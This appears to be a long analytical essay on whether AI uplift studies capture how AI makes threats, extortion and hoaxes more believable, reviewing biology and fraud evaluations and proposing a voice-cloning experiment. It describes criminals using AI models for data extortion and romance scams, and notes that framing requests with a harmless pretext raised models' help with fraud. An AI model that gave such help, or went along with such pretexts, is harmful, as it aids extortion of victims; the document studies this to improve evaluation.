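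AI may make it harder for police to make the judgement Johnson's sheriff faced. In 2023, an animation like that one presumably took many hours to build by hand, and putting that much work into a single person is a reason to worry about whoever did it. A video that takes a minute to generate is weaker evidence of obsession. Police would have less evidence for judging the threat, but the person in the video might be just as afraid.

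Officials respond much faster when the apparent danger is to a school. In Youngsville, Louisiana, staff ordered everyone to shelter in place after an image spread online of a student who seemed to be pointing a gun near a campus window. Local radio station KPEL reports that the student admitted generating it with AI, and that police considered the threat credible because the picture was so realistic. MyBellinghamNow's *Bellingham student facing felony charge over AI gun threat* reports that officers in Washington state traced an AI image of a gun on a middle-school campus to a 12-year-old, who could face a felony harassment charge. The Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Threat made against Michigan school was generated using AI, officials say* (2025) reports that someone in Kingston, Michigan, used a student's photo in a threat against the schools, and that police identified the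 students involved.

These images are fabricated proof, since they seem to show a gun where there wasn't one. The difference in speed also makes sense, because closing a school for an hour is a small disruption compared with a shooting, whereas protecting one judge for months is expensive and the sheriff had no deadline. But the same caution means a school will often close on much weaker evidence than a realistic picture. The New York Times describes a serial *swatter*, someone who makes false emergency calls to bring out armed police, who used simulated gunfire to get a Washington high school locked down for 20 minutes. The article groups him with criminals who use AI but doesn't say that AI produced the sound, and an ordinary recording would have worked. The National Association of Attorneys General has said that AI "significantly intensified" swatting. Showing that would require comparing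 calls with and without AI, which the article doesn't do.

Few of these incidents include a demand, so they are closer to announcements of harm or false alarms than to threats in the strict sense. The OECD's *Florida Man Arrested for Using AI Deepfake Video in False Crime Report* (2026) describes the case furthest from a threat, in which a man allegedly gave the police a fake video of two Black men breaking into a patrol car. He only wanted the officers to believe it. A count of AI-enabled threats should exclude this case, though the software would be just as useful to someone making a demand.

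### Data extortion

In data extortion, criminals steal an organisation's files and threaten to publish them. They have to break into a network and then make a demand that the victim will take seriously. The *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a criminal who got help from AI with both. He used the company's coding agent in attacks that may have affected at least 17 organisations within about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. He usually demanded between $75,000 and $500,000.

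Most of the model's help was with the intrusion. Anthropic divides the operation into five phases, and the first four concern getting into networks and taking data. In the fifth, the model analysed stolen financial records to work out how much to demand and wrote each victim a ransom note that mentioned facts about them.

The intrusion made the threat credible because it gave the criminal files he could publish, so he did not need to fabricate proof. Tests of a model's hacking ability are designed to measure help with intrusions, so an evaluator who already runs them would count that help twice by including it in credibility uplift.

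Such tests would leave out AI's help with the demand, and the value of that help is uncertain. Facts from the stolen files may have convinced some victims that the thief really had their data, which victims often can't check for themselves. But a thief can also prove he has the data by showing a victim some of the files, which doesn't require AI.

In the formula for when a target complies, setting the price changes *D*, the cost of meeting the demand, but not the target's belief. Criminals who ask for too little collect less than they could have, and those who ask for too much may get nothing. Meurs and colleagues assumed that criminals know how much each victim would pay, which is more realistic when a model can read the victim's accounts. Criminals could then collect more from the same number of victims, even if nobody found the threats more believable.

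The two kinds of help are hard to separate, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a criminal working alone breaks into four organisations, and a quarter of the victims pay $100,000 each. He makes $100,000. Now suppose AI lets him break into 16 organisations, and better pricing raises the average payment to $150,000.

| Illustrative income | Ordinary demand | Demand with AI help |
|---|---|---|
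| Intrusion without AI | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| Intrusion with AI help | $400,000 | $600,000 |

AI help with the demand is worth $50,000 to a criminal who breaks in unaided and $200,000 to one who already has AI help with the break-in. It accounts for either 10% or 40% of the total $500,000 gain, depending on which kind of help the evaluator adds first. The evaluator could avoid this problem by reporting two multipliers, 4 for the intrusion and 1.5 for the demand.

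Nobody can fill in such a table for the real case, because Anthropic does not say whether any of the organisations paid. Anthropic concludes that one operator with AI can do the work of a criminal team. That may be right, but this operator brought his own preferred methods, and the company could not observe what he would have managed without the model. Some of the experts Murray and colleagues consulted would also doubt that a well-written note makes much difference to whether a firm pays.

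The FBI, by contrast, hears about some of the payments but not about the criminals' requests to a chatbot, and a victim who receives a ransom note can't tell whether AI wrote it. This probably explains why only 16 of the 3,611 ransomware complaints in 2025 mentioned AI. To measure what AI adds, someone would have to match a developer's records to the outcomes for particular victims. Anthropic shared technical indicators of the attacks with partners after it banned the accounts, but it did so to prevent further abuse.

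In another case from Anthropic's report, a criminal on a Russian-speaking forum showed how he used Claude to turn data from infected computers into profiles of their owners' habits and interests. A further case involved a Telegram bot that offered several AI models, including Claude, to people running romance scams. The bot had more than 10,000 monthly users and helped them write to targets in the US, Japan and Korea. Anthropic thinks it let non-native speakers avoid the awkward phrasing that often gives a scammer away.

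A romance scam can prepare for a threat, though it isn't one itself, since many sextortion cases start with a friendly stranger. The bot is the best evidence here that criminals want AI for long conversations, because ten thousand people tried the service in a month. It's weak evidence that the conversations work, because Anthropic gives no figure for how many targets replied or paid.

### False claims of a biological or chemical attack

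Someone who claims to have released a pathogen, or threatens to, may do harm without any lab equipment. The Genetic Literacy Project's *AI and terrorism*, by a writer with long experience of controlling outbreaks, argues that such claims and threats are a more immediate danger than new AI-designed diseases. It says a rogue actor could use existing tools to fake audio and video of an attack, and that the reaction could destabilise a region. It recommends that health and security agencies rehearse checking such recordings and agree in advance on the standard of evidence they would apply.

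The argument includes no example of such a fake, but hoaxes without AI are common enough, and they show what a hoaxer could already do. In April 1997 someone sent a package with a misspelt anthrax label to the Washington offices of B'nai B'rith, a Jewish organisation. Emergency services kept more than 100 people inside for hours before tests found nothing dangerous. In the autumn of 2001 Clayton Waagner, an anti-abortion extremist, posted hundreds of letters to American clinics with false claims that they contained anthrax. He didn't need AI to send that many, and he needed little proof because real anthrax letters killed five people that same autumn.

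Officials have good reason to respond to thin evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack would cause $10 billion of harm and a response that costs $5 million would prevent it. Responding makes sense if the chance that the claim is true exceeds one in 2,000. An anonymous letter might well meet that threshold, and a convincing video would then add little to the decision to respond. The video could have more effect on the scale of the response. Officials might close one building after a letter to one office, but restrict travel across a country after seeing footage of people collapsing in several cities.

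Officials could show that a reported outbreak was fake within hours or days, because a real one puts patients in hospital and produces samples that laboratories can test, although people might panic before then. A threat to release a pathogen next week is harder to dismiss because there would be no patients yet even if the threat were real. Officials can only assess whether the person is capable of doing what he says.

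Past experience suggests that terrorists who try to use chemical or biological weapons usually can't make effective ones. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had trained scientists and hundreds of millions of dollars, but its 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people. When al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch added chlorine to its bombs in 2006 and 2007, the blasts caused the deaths. Islamic State later controlled more people than live in New York City and still produced only weak mustard gas. The anthrax letters of 2001 did contain a real weapon, but the FBI concluded that they came from a researcher in the US government's biodefence programme. Sceptics cite this record to warn against alarm about terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, and AI would have to make a large difference to change the pattern.

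The same record is less reassuring about false claims. In November 2001, Osama bin Laden told a Pakistani journalist that he had chemical and nuclear weapons and might use them if America used such weapons on him. This was a deterrent threat, and the nuclear part was almost certainly a bluff. It needed no fabricated proof, and American officials were already inclined to believe such claims after the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, partly because defectors had falsely said that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, which officials feared he might pass to terrorists. About 200,000 Iraqi civilians and more than 4,400 American service members died in the war. The decision to invade had many causes, so those deaths can't be attributed to one false claim. But mistaken beliefs about such weapons have contributed to far more deaths than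 terrorists have caused with the weapons themselves.

In these cases, officials' existing beliefs mattered more than the quality of the evidence, and AI may be changing those beliefs independently of the four contributions. The heads of leading AI companies have warned publicly that their systems could help people make dangerous pathogens. These warnings may well be justified, but they also make an amateur's claim to have a pathogen more plausible than it would have been ten years ago, much as the cartels' reputation helped the man who phoned Del Mastro. A bluffer gets this advantage without using a chatbot, so comparing people with and without access to a model would not reveal it.

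## Checking what current uplift studies would record

Researchers usually measure uplift by comparing people who have access to a model with people who don't. This works well for finding out whether the model helps someone make something or write a plan. It may or may not detect a threat that succeeds because the target believes it, depending on what the researchers choose to score.

### The design and the ratio

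In a typical uplift study, researchers recruit people with little relevant training to stand in for novice attackers. They give some participants an AI model and the rest only the internet, set everyone the same task and compare the results. The task is a safe substitute for the harmful act. For example, participants might try to get bacteria to make a harmless protein, or plan an attack that nobody will carry out.

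Vaccaro and colleagues recommend three conditions. People work with search engines and their other usual tools in one, the model works alone in another, and people work with the model in the third. Comparing the people who had the model with the people who didn't gives the *uplift ratio*:

U = performance with AI ÷ performance without it

If 10% of people complete a task unaided and 25% complete it with AI, U is 2.5. A U of 1 means AI made no difference. The model-only condition shows whether the people contributed anything, since someone who just copies the model's answer will score the same as the model.

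The ratio is undefined when nobody succeeds without AI, because the baseline is then zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat U as infinite in that case and call it a "novel-capability flag", which warrants the closest scrutiny. But whether the baseline is zero depends on which step the evaluator scores. If the evaluator scores a voice cloner on imitating a stranger's daughter, U would be infinite, because almost nobody can do that unaided. If the evaluator instead scores whether the parents pay, which is closer to the harm, U would be finite and perhaps small, because callers demanded ransoms for fake kidnappings long before voice cloning.

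A ratio of percentages also has a ceiling. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to recruit enough people to detect the smallest effect that matters for safety, and give a U of 5 as an example. If a threat already works on more than one target in five, no AI system can reach a U of 5, because more than 100% of targets would have to comply. By the rough estimate from Thorn's survey, about a third of demands for money succeeded, so U could not exceed about 3. AI that raised the success rate from a third to two-thirds would double the number of people who pay, but its U would be only 2. An evaluator studying threats would need a lower threshold, and should report the change in percentage points as well as the ratio.

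Researchers also disagree about what "uplift" means. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which sets out 33 guidelines, compares several usages. RAND, a US research organisation, uses the word for any improvement in human performance, while the UK AI Security Institute reserves it for help with harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely uses it, and when it does, it is referring to differences between versions of a model. The guidelines define randomized controlled trials of AI broadly enough to include effects on behaviour or wellbeing, though they concentrate on performance. Even under this broad definition, researchers measure the people who were given the AI, not the target of a threat.

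### Biology trials

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The 153 participants, recruited around Boston, were mostly undergraduates, and all had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks modelled on the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-seven, chosen at random, could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. The other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The staff who tested the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

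Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which gives a U of 0.79. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with either a large benefit or a large handicap. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. The AI group did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%) and had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated a 1.4-fold improvement, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

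Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the chats and laboratory notebooks from the trial. For a DNA assembly task, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, and Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of them as requesting the right ones. But many of the 56 had asked for several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right materials and the right method, and 12 of them succeeded. Some of the failures that others attributed to a lack of hands-on skill may therefore have come from bad advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could find more uplift.

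*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to make a precursor of insulin. On the first attempt, three of the five who had ChatGPT succeeded, as did one of the five who had only the internet. This gives a U of 3, but one more success in the internet group would have halved it. The researchers advise choosing tasks that almost nobody can finish unaided, to leave room for improvement, but this pushes the baseline towards zero, where the ratio is least stable.

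A trial in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) came close to that extreme. Reflection, an AI developer, had novices plan how to reconstruct a virus, ten using its Beam model and ten using another AI model, Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. The median was zero in both groups, so a ratio of medians would be undefined.

Reflection's baseline is Kimi K3, so its comparison can show what releasing Beam would add when Kimi K3 is already available, but not what AI adds overall. For example, two equally good voice cloners each have a U of 1 against the other, however many parents they fool.

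Uplift looks larger when people only have to give answers or write code. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those without, and they beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four problem sets where a comparison was possible. Models working alone often did better than novices using them. This is a good argument for the model-only condition, because a study without it would have underestimated what a novice could get by copying the model's answers.

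*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study of planning, conducted for Amazon. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The 527 participants, most of whom had a little relevant education, wrote plans for hypothetical attacks. Some never had access to the AI model, some had it from the start, and others wrote a plan without it and then revised that plan with it. Experts who didn't know which plans involved AI rated the accuracy and completeness of each step and the plan's chances of success.

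The experts rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's in 19% to 69% of cases, depending on the type of weapon. These rates exceeded the study's threshold for all four types, so a test of outputs alone would have flagged all of them. When the researchers compared the model with the internet, they found material uplift only for radiological weapons. Amazon then added safeguards, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when retested.

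Researchers disagree about how strong the evidence of uplift should be. Gupta and colleagues required that both new and revised plans improve by at least 10% of the scale, and that the improvement be statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such corrections can hide real risks, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. The 2026 guidelines set a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, ten times stricter than the usual 0.05. Romero-Severson and colleagues would replace formal hypothesis testing in these studies with detailed descriptions of what people did. Two evaluators could therefore look at the same data and disagree about whether there was uplift.

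### The fraud and cybercrime evaluation

Of these studies, *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, comes closest to covering threats. It tests AI help with romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. The researchers varied the offender's technical skill and whether he worked alone or in a group. For each version they wrote twelve fixed requests, two for each of six stages from planning to scaling up. One set of requests stated the criminal aim, and another gave a harmless reason, such as preparing a talk on security. They ran 1,674 of these twelve-request sequences on 14 models, for a total of 20,088 tests.

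An AI grader scored every response on two six-point scales. *Actionability* is how ready the response is to use in a crime. A refusal scores 1, generic information scores 2, material ready to use scores 4, and a tool that runs almost by itself scores 6. *Information synthesis* is how far the response goes beyond what a web search would provide. On actionability, 88.5% of responses scored 1 or 2, meaning the model refused or gave nothing usable. On information synthesis, 67.5% scored 1 or 2.

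Only 5.6% of responses scored 4 or more for actionability, but the share rose to 22.5% among models with deliberately weakened safety training. Giving a harmless reason for a request raised the average actionability score by 0.86 points. Mai and colleagues conclude that text models currently give limited help with these crimes. This may no longer hold, since the models date from 2025 or earlier, although the newer and larger models tested did not consistently score higher.

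The results can't be turned into an uplift ratio, because nobody did the tasks without AI. Experts instead judged what a web search would have provided, and Mai and colleagues list the missing comparison as a limitation. The tests also covered only text. The AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* warns that images, audio and video may give different levels of uplift. Most fabricated proof takes those forms, including the voice in the Martinez call if it was a clone.

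One of the six stages includes building rapport with victims and deceiving them, so the evaluation touches on belief. But the grader saw only text, and a message can be ready to send without convincing anyone. Mai and colleagues cite an experiment by Fred Heiding and Simon Lermen in which AI-written phishing emails deceived 11% of the older volunteers. That figure describes what happened to the recipients, but it isn't a measure of uplift either, since calculating U would also require the success rate of emails written without AI.

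### What the studies score

In each of these designs, researchers score something that the user or the model produced.

| Study | What the researchers scored | Would a successful bluff count? |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Samples from the laboratory tasks | No |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Completed steps and the protein in the final sample | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Solutions to biology problems | No |
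| Gupta and colleagues | Experts' ratings of attack plans | No, because the plan has to include a working weapon |
| Reflection | A written plan, against 14 indicators of laboratory success | No |
| Mai and colleagues | How usable and informative the model's text was | Only through the quality of the text |

The nine earlier studies that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, including work by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, similarly measure the quality of plans, the accuracy of answers and the completion of hacking challenges. These outcomes would miss a ransom extracted with a bluff, even though it is a harm and Vaccaro and colleagues want uplift to capture harm. The *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* call this kind of gap "construct underrepresentation", meaning that the outcome captures only part of what the researchers want to measure. It is a fault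 only in a study that claims to cover misuse in general, so it is not a fault in the study by Hong and colleagues, who claimed to measure laboratory performance and did so.

Two of the biology studies came close to including whether people believe a threat. Romero-Severson and colleagues imagine an unskilled attacker who wants only to cause "a public disturbance", and suggest measuring his uplift by whether he can complete the protocol with poor supplies. But he may be able to cause a disturbance without completing it, as the sender of the 1997 package to B'nai B'rith did with a misspelt label. Gupta and colleagues mention that an attack plan could also cover warnings and messages after the attack, but they left both out and required every weapon scenario to aim for at least 100 casualties. (The nuclear task stopped at acquiring and moving material.) A plan for a hoax would fall outside that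 scope even if the hoax could cause the evacuation of a city centre.

The ratio can account for how targets respond, since "performance" could be the share of targets who comply. But Vaccaro and colleagues' method for choosing safe substitute tasks would need an addition. They propose describing each task by 18 features, such as its complexity, how much programming it takes and how easily someone could detect it, and then checking how closely the substitute resembles the real act. One feature is knowledge of social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving something away, but none describes how the target reacts. A substitute could therefore match a real threat on every feature without frightening anybody.

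### Reporting standards and system cards

Better reporting would make it easier to see when a test ignores hoaxes. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how AI developers report chemical and biological benchmark tests. Developers would state which threat a test is relevant to, what result would rule a danger in or out, and how people perform on the same test, or why no human comparison is possible. The standard covers the quality of the report, not of the test, so a developer could meet it with a test that ignores hoaxes. But a reader who knows which threat the developer had in mind can at least notice what the test leaves out.

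Developers publish many of their safety results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a standard set of evaluations of how the model handles requests about the company's usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 reports "harmless response rates" on harmful requests and "over-refusal rates" on benign ones. The earlier Claude Mythos Preview had a harmless response rate of 97.84%, according to *Section 8*, part of an outside summary of that model's card.

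Requests for help with extortion or harassment may well count towards such rates. If so, the rate measures how often the model handled them safely, which matters for a refusal policy, but not what happens to a target when the model complies. Two models could both have a rate of 98% while one wrote clumsy threats in the remaining 2% of cases and the other wrote convincing ones. If a user asked only for a recording of a woman crying and apologising, an evaluator might reasonably class the request as benign and count a refusal against the model.

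The thresholds in developers' safety frameworks mostly concern abilities more drastic than making a threat credible. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity because, with the right tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Someone can falsely claim to have broken into a company without that ability. Gupta and colleagues found that the frameworks' thresholds for CBRN weapons largely require that a model can help non-experts reliably produce and deploy a weapon. A model could make hoaxes much more convincing without coming near either threshold.

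### Reasons for leaving credibility out

Severity is the most obvious reason to concentrate on real weapons. If AI raised the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people by one in 10,000, that would mean 100 extra deaths a year on average. Raffile counts a little over 60 young people worldwide who died by suicide after financial sextortion in about five years, and AI may have played no part in many of those cases. The attack figure is invented, and known deaths are only part of the harm from sextortion, but an evaluator with money for one study could reasonably choose pathogens.

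Evaluators may still have reason to test threats, because the comparison ranks dangers but leaves out how much work each test takes. Hong and colleagues needed a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks, while Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people to recruit 527 participants and had 67 experts grade the plans. An experiment on whether people believe a recording would need neither a laboratory nor weapons experts, though it would need careful ethical review. Threats already do harm on a large scale, so evaluators could also check their predictions against real cases much sooner.

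Existing uplift studies rely heavily on judgement, including when they assess artifacts. This weakens one reason evaluators may have for preferring artifacts, which is that testing a sample for the right protein seems easier than measuring belief. Gupta and colleagues asked experts to estimate the chance that a plan would cause mass casualties, though nobody would carry it out. In the fraud evaluation, the AI grader's agreement with human experts on actionability was 0.72, where 1 would be perfect, and the experts' agreement with one another was 0.85. Even in the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues lowered the pass mark for one task after the study had finished, though before they knew who had used AI. Whether a target paid is as clear an outcome as any of these. Fear is harder to measure, but Dutton and colleagues did so with a questionnaire.

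Another possible reason is overlap with existing tests. Tests for fabricated sexual images cover one way of making a threat more serious, and tests of hacking ability cover the intrusion that makes data extortion credible. Tests of fraud and persuasion cover less of the problem than their names suggest. Mai and colleagues based their scenarios partly on the English offence of fraud by false representation, which requires a statement that the offender knows is or might be untrue or misleading, but a sextortionist who has real images and intends to send them may be telling the truth. The three crimes they chose also work mainly by winning the victim's trust, not by threatening harm. No participant in Akbulut and colleagues' persuasion experiments faced a threat.

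Where tests overlap, an evaluator who adds up their results may count the same harm twice. Suppose, for illustration, that AI contributed to 100 successful threats. It fabricated a sexual image in 40 of them and made the threat more believable in 75, including 15 where it did both. Adding 40 and 75 gives 115 cases instead of 100. The evaluator can avoid this by recording each case once and noting every way in which AI contributed. Before a model's release there are no cases to record, so it is safer to report artifact uplift and credibility uplift separately and never add them. The risk of double counting is a good reason not to fold threats into a single misuse score, but evaluators can still measure them.

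### Bluffs and the skill they need

The case for measuring credibility begins with harm that involves no dangerous output, as in the Martinez call. None of the designs in the table would record that harm. It is unclear how much of this harm AI causes. Victims mentioned AI in only about 2% of extortion complaints to the FBI in 2025, but they can't report AI use they don't notice.

Bluffing also takes much less skill than the real act. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 144 of the 153 participants did not complete the core tasks for making a virus, but any of them could have claimed to have made one. An evaluator could fairly conclude from the trial that mid-2025 models gave novices only modest help in the laboratory, but the trial did not test whether those models made a false claim more believable.

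The written tests may be more informative about bluffs, because a bluffer only has to appear capable, and a model that helps a novice answer questions like an expert might help with that. Zhang and colleagues found large uplift on written and computer-based problems, while uplift in the laboratory was small. Researchers often treat this gap as a warning that such tests exaggerate the danger, which is probably true for a real attack. However, none of these studies checked whether anyone would be fooled by a bluff, and officials can look at other things, such as whether the person has access to a laboratory.

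The ease of bluffing is also a reason to expect little uplift. Waagner's hoax anthrax letters frightened clinics across the United States in 2001 without any help from AI. If nine out of ten people could already write a hoax letter that would close a building, U for that task could not exceed 1.11. Many people could make such threats because they take so little skill, but for the same reason AI would not help them much. Uplift should be larger where a convincing bluff needs something that people can't easily fake on their own, such as a particular person's voice.

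Even then, criminals might not use the ability. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue that risk depends on what a tool can do, how often criminals adopt it, and how much damage they do with it. For example, language models write good phishing emails, but the FBI saw no notable rise in phishing complaints in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out. An industry group's count of phishing attacks dropped suddenly that March, which the group attributed to the closure of a service that gave away web domains. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing emails was probably not what limited the criminals.

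They also cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If some threateners do the same, they don't want a more convincing message. But this filtering makes sense when each reply takes a scammer hours of work, and it would make less sense if a chatbot handled the replies. The phishing figures are also old, and the FBI counted more than 22,000 complaints that mentioned AI in 2025.

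Lukošiūtė and Swanda's argument counts against present tests, because they measure what a model can do and largely leave out its impact, which for a threat falls on the target. The argument would apply equally to a test of credibility. If an experiment found that a cloned voice doubled the number of parents who believed a kidnapper, evaluators would still need case data to estimate how many kidnappers would bother to clone a voice.

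## Testing whether AI makes threats more believable

To test whether people believe a cloned voice, an evaluator could mostly combine techniques from existing controlled studies of nuclear threats, extremist propaganda, bomb hoaxes and scam calls. The difficult parts are asking the right question and finding out what people would believe when frightened without causing them serious distress.

### A proposed study

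The evaluator would first choose one kind of threat. Fake kidnapping is a good candidate because a stranger makes the threat, it works only if the target believes it, and few people can imitate a particular person's voice unaided. Sextortion is better documented but would make a poor first study because many of its targets are children and the materials could be illegal to produce. A target also knows when an image of her is fabricated, so the experiment would have to test whether an audience would believe it.

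The next step is to choose a baseline, which should be the most believable threat the same person could make without AI. For a fake kidnapping call that uses a clone of the child's voice, the baseline is the same call with another person's voice in place of the clone. Comparing the cloned voice with a call in which no child is heard would exaggerate what AI adds, because a stranger's sobbing might convince some parents.

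Researchers made a real-world version of this kind of comparison using a Russian propaganda site that started using AI partway through its existence. PsyPost's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* describes how they randomly assigned 880 American adults to read the site's articles on the invasion of Ukraine from either before or after the change. Readers found the site about equally credible in both periods, while the range of topics it covered nearly doubled. But other things at the site may have changed at the same time. An evaluator can avoid that problem by producing the versions with and without AI under the same conditions.

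A few vetted staff would play the threatener and make the materials twice, once with the AI system and once without it, using the same outline, time and budget. Consenting actors would supply the voices, and nobody would clone a participant's relative. A specialist in victim support would approve each recording, and the staff would keep all of them on a closed system. The actors would also record a version for a scenario in which the kidnapping is real.

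The participants would be adults who had agreed to judge simulated threats and knew that nobody was in danger. The evaluator would turn away anyone who had experienced kidnapping, stalking or extortion. Each participant would first listen to a few minutes of ordinary speech by one actor and imagine that this person was a close relative. A computer would then choose at random which of three calls they heard:

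- a real kidnapping, with the relative's own voice
- a bluff, with another person's voice
- a bluff, with a clone of the relative's voice

Half of the people assigned to each call would first read a short notice about voice cloning. The credibility uplift would be the difference in how much people believe the two kinds of bluff. Including the real kidnapping would test whether people can tell a true threat from a false one. Comparing people who read the notice with those who didn't would show how much their belief depends on what they already know about cloning.

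Participants would answer the main questions right after the call, before anyone mentioned AI to those who had not read the notice. The evaluator would then tell them whether the kidnapping in their scenario was real, explain how to check such a call and give them a contact for support. The next day, the evaluator would ask whether the recording still bothered them.

### Choosing what to measure

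An evaluator could measure at least five outcomes, each with a different weakness.

| Outcome | How to measure it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated belief | The percentage chance that refusing would bring the threatened harm | People may not know what they would believe under pressure |
| Intended compliance | Whether they would pay, and how much | Imaginary money costs nothing |
| Time taken to seek help or verify | Minutes until they try to reach the relative or ask someone for advice in a simulated call | Volunteers expect a trick and may check early |
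| Distress | A short questionnaire before, after and the next day | The safeguards keep distress low, so the result understates real fear |
| Correct detection of bluffs | The share of true and false threats that people classify correctly | A person who gets it wrong may still refuse to pay |

Stated belief comes closest to the definition of threat credibility, so it should be the main outcome, but it can't replace intended compliance, as experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz show. They asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft. Participants first read a vague version of the warning, then an explicit nuclear threat that either Vladimir Putin or an automated system would carry out. After each version, they estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning, and said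 whether they would support ignoring it.

In the first survey, of 800 members of the public, 35% thought nuclear use was more likely than not after the vague warning, and 56% thought so after an explicit threat. Support for using missiles and aircraft changed much less, falling from 54% to 45%. Automating the threat raised the average estimate of the likelihood of nuclear use by another 12 percentage points. A second survey, of about 1,060 people, used milder wording and again found automated threats more credible, but their effect on willingness to give in was no longer statistically significant.

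Among 117 Members of Parliament, the pattern was reversed. Automation barely changed their estimate of the danger (39.1%, compared with 38.5%), but it made them about nine points less likely to support crossing Russia's line. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs were less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters. An evaluator who had asked only about belief would have concluded that automation made no difference to MPs. (AI was part of the imagined weapon in these surveys, so the results say nothing about whether AI helps people make threats.)

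Belief and compliance don't always go together in telephone scams either. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people often complied with scam callers while saying they were suspicious. The formula for compliance predicts this when the loss is large.

The time a target takes to verify the threat may be the most useful practical measure, because a target who checks early may never pay. In a simulation, participants could press a button at any moment to phone the relative or ask a friend for advice. If the clone delayed the button press by several minutes, it would give a caller more time to collect money, even if participants ended up believing the threat no more than they would have without the clone.

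Measuring belief several times would show when people become convinced. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) describes an experiment in which three groups watched a simulated phone scam in five stages. The groups received different AI-generated alerts, or none, and the researchers examined whether people believed they were hearing a scam and whether they intended to end the call. The experiment tested a defence, but an evaluator could use the same design to test a threat, with the voice appearing at one stage. However, a video can't react to the viewer as a caller can.

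### Why realism ratings are not enough

Many researchers who study synthetic media ask people whether a recording sounds real. This is easier than simulating a threat, but it doesn't directly test whether AI makes threats more believable. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 people and played short clips to 604 listeners. They asked one group one question and a separate group another, and got quite different answers.

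One group heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was a clone of the voice in the other, listeners said "same person" about 80% of the time. For pairs of real people with similar voices, the typical listener said it only 11% of the time, so listeners weren't simply saying "same" to everything. The other group heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices.

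A parent is like the first group because she is listening for her daughter and nobody has asked her whether the voice is synthetic. Asking participants about realism would make them consider that the voice might be fake, which many targets don't. It would also leave out the rest of the threat. A father whose daughter is sitting next to him won't believe even a perfect clone, while a mother who hasn't been able to reach her daughter all day may believe a poor one.

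The clone might fool real families less often, because Barrington and colleagues used voices that listeners didn't know. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, which also tested unfamiliar voices, points out that people have detailed and robust memories of the voices of partners and friends. The proposed study would probably overestimate uplift, because listening to an actor for a few minutes can't create that kind of memory.

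An evaluator also needs to measure belief in threats that are true. The best illustration is a study of text, *Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible?* Baele, Naserian and Katz (2025) showed a mix of genuine paragraphs and ones written by a language model to academics who had published research on the language of Islamic State (ISIS) magazines. They ran a similar survey on forum posts by incels, an online subculture of men hostile to women. When the ISIS experts didn't know that AI had written any of the paragraphs, they attributed 87% of the fake ones to the group, according to CREST's summary for practitioners, *Artificial Intelligence and Extremism*.

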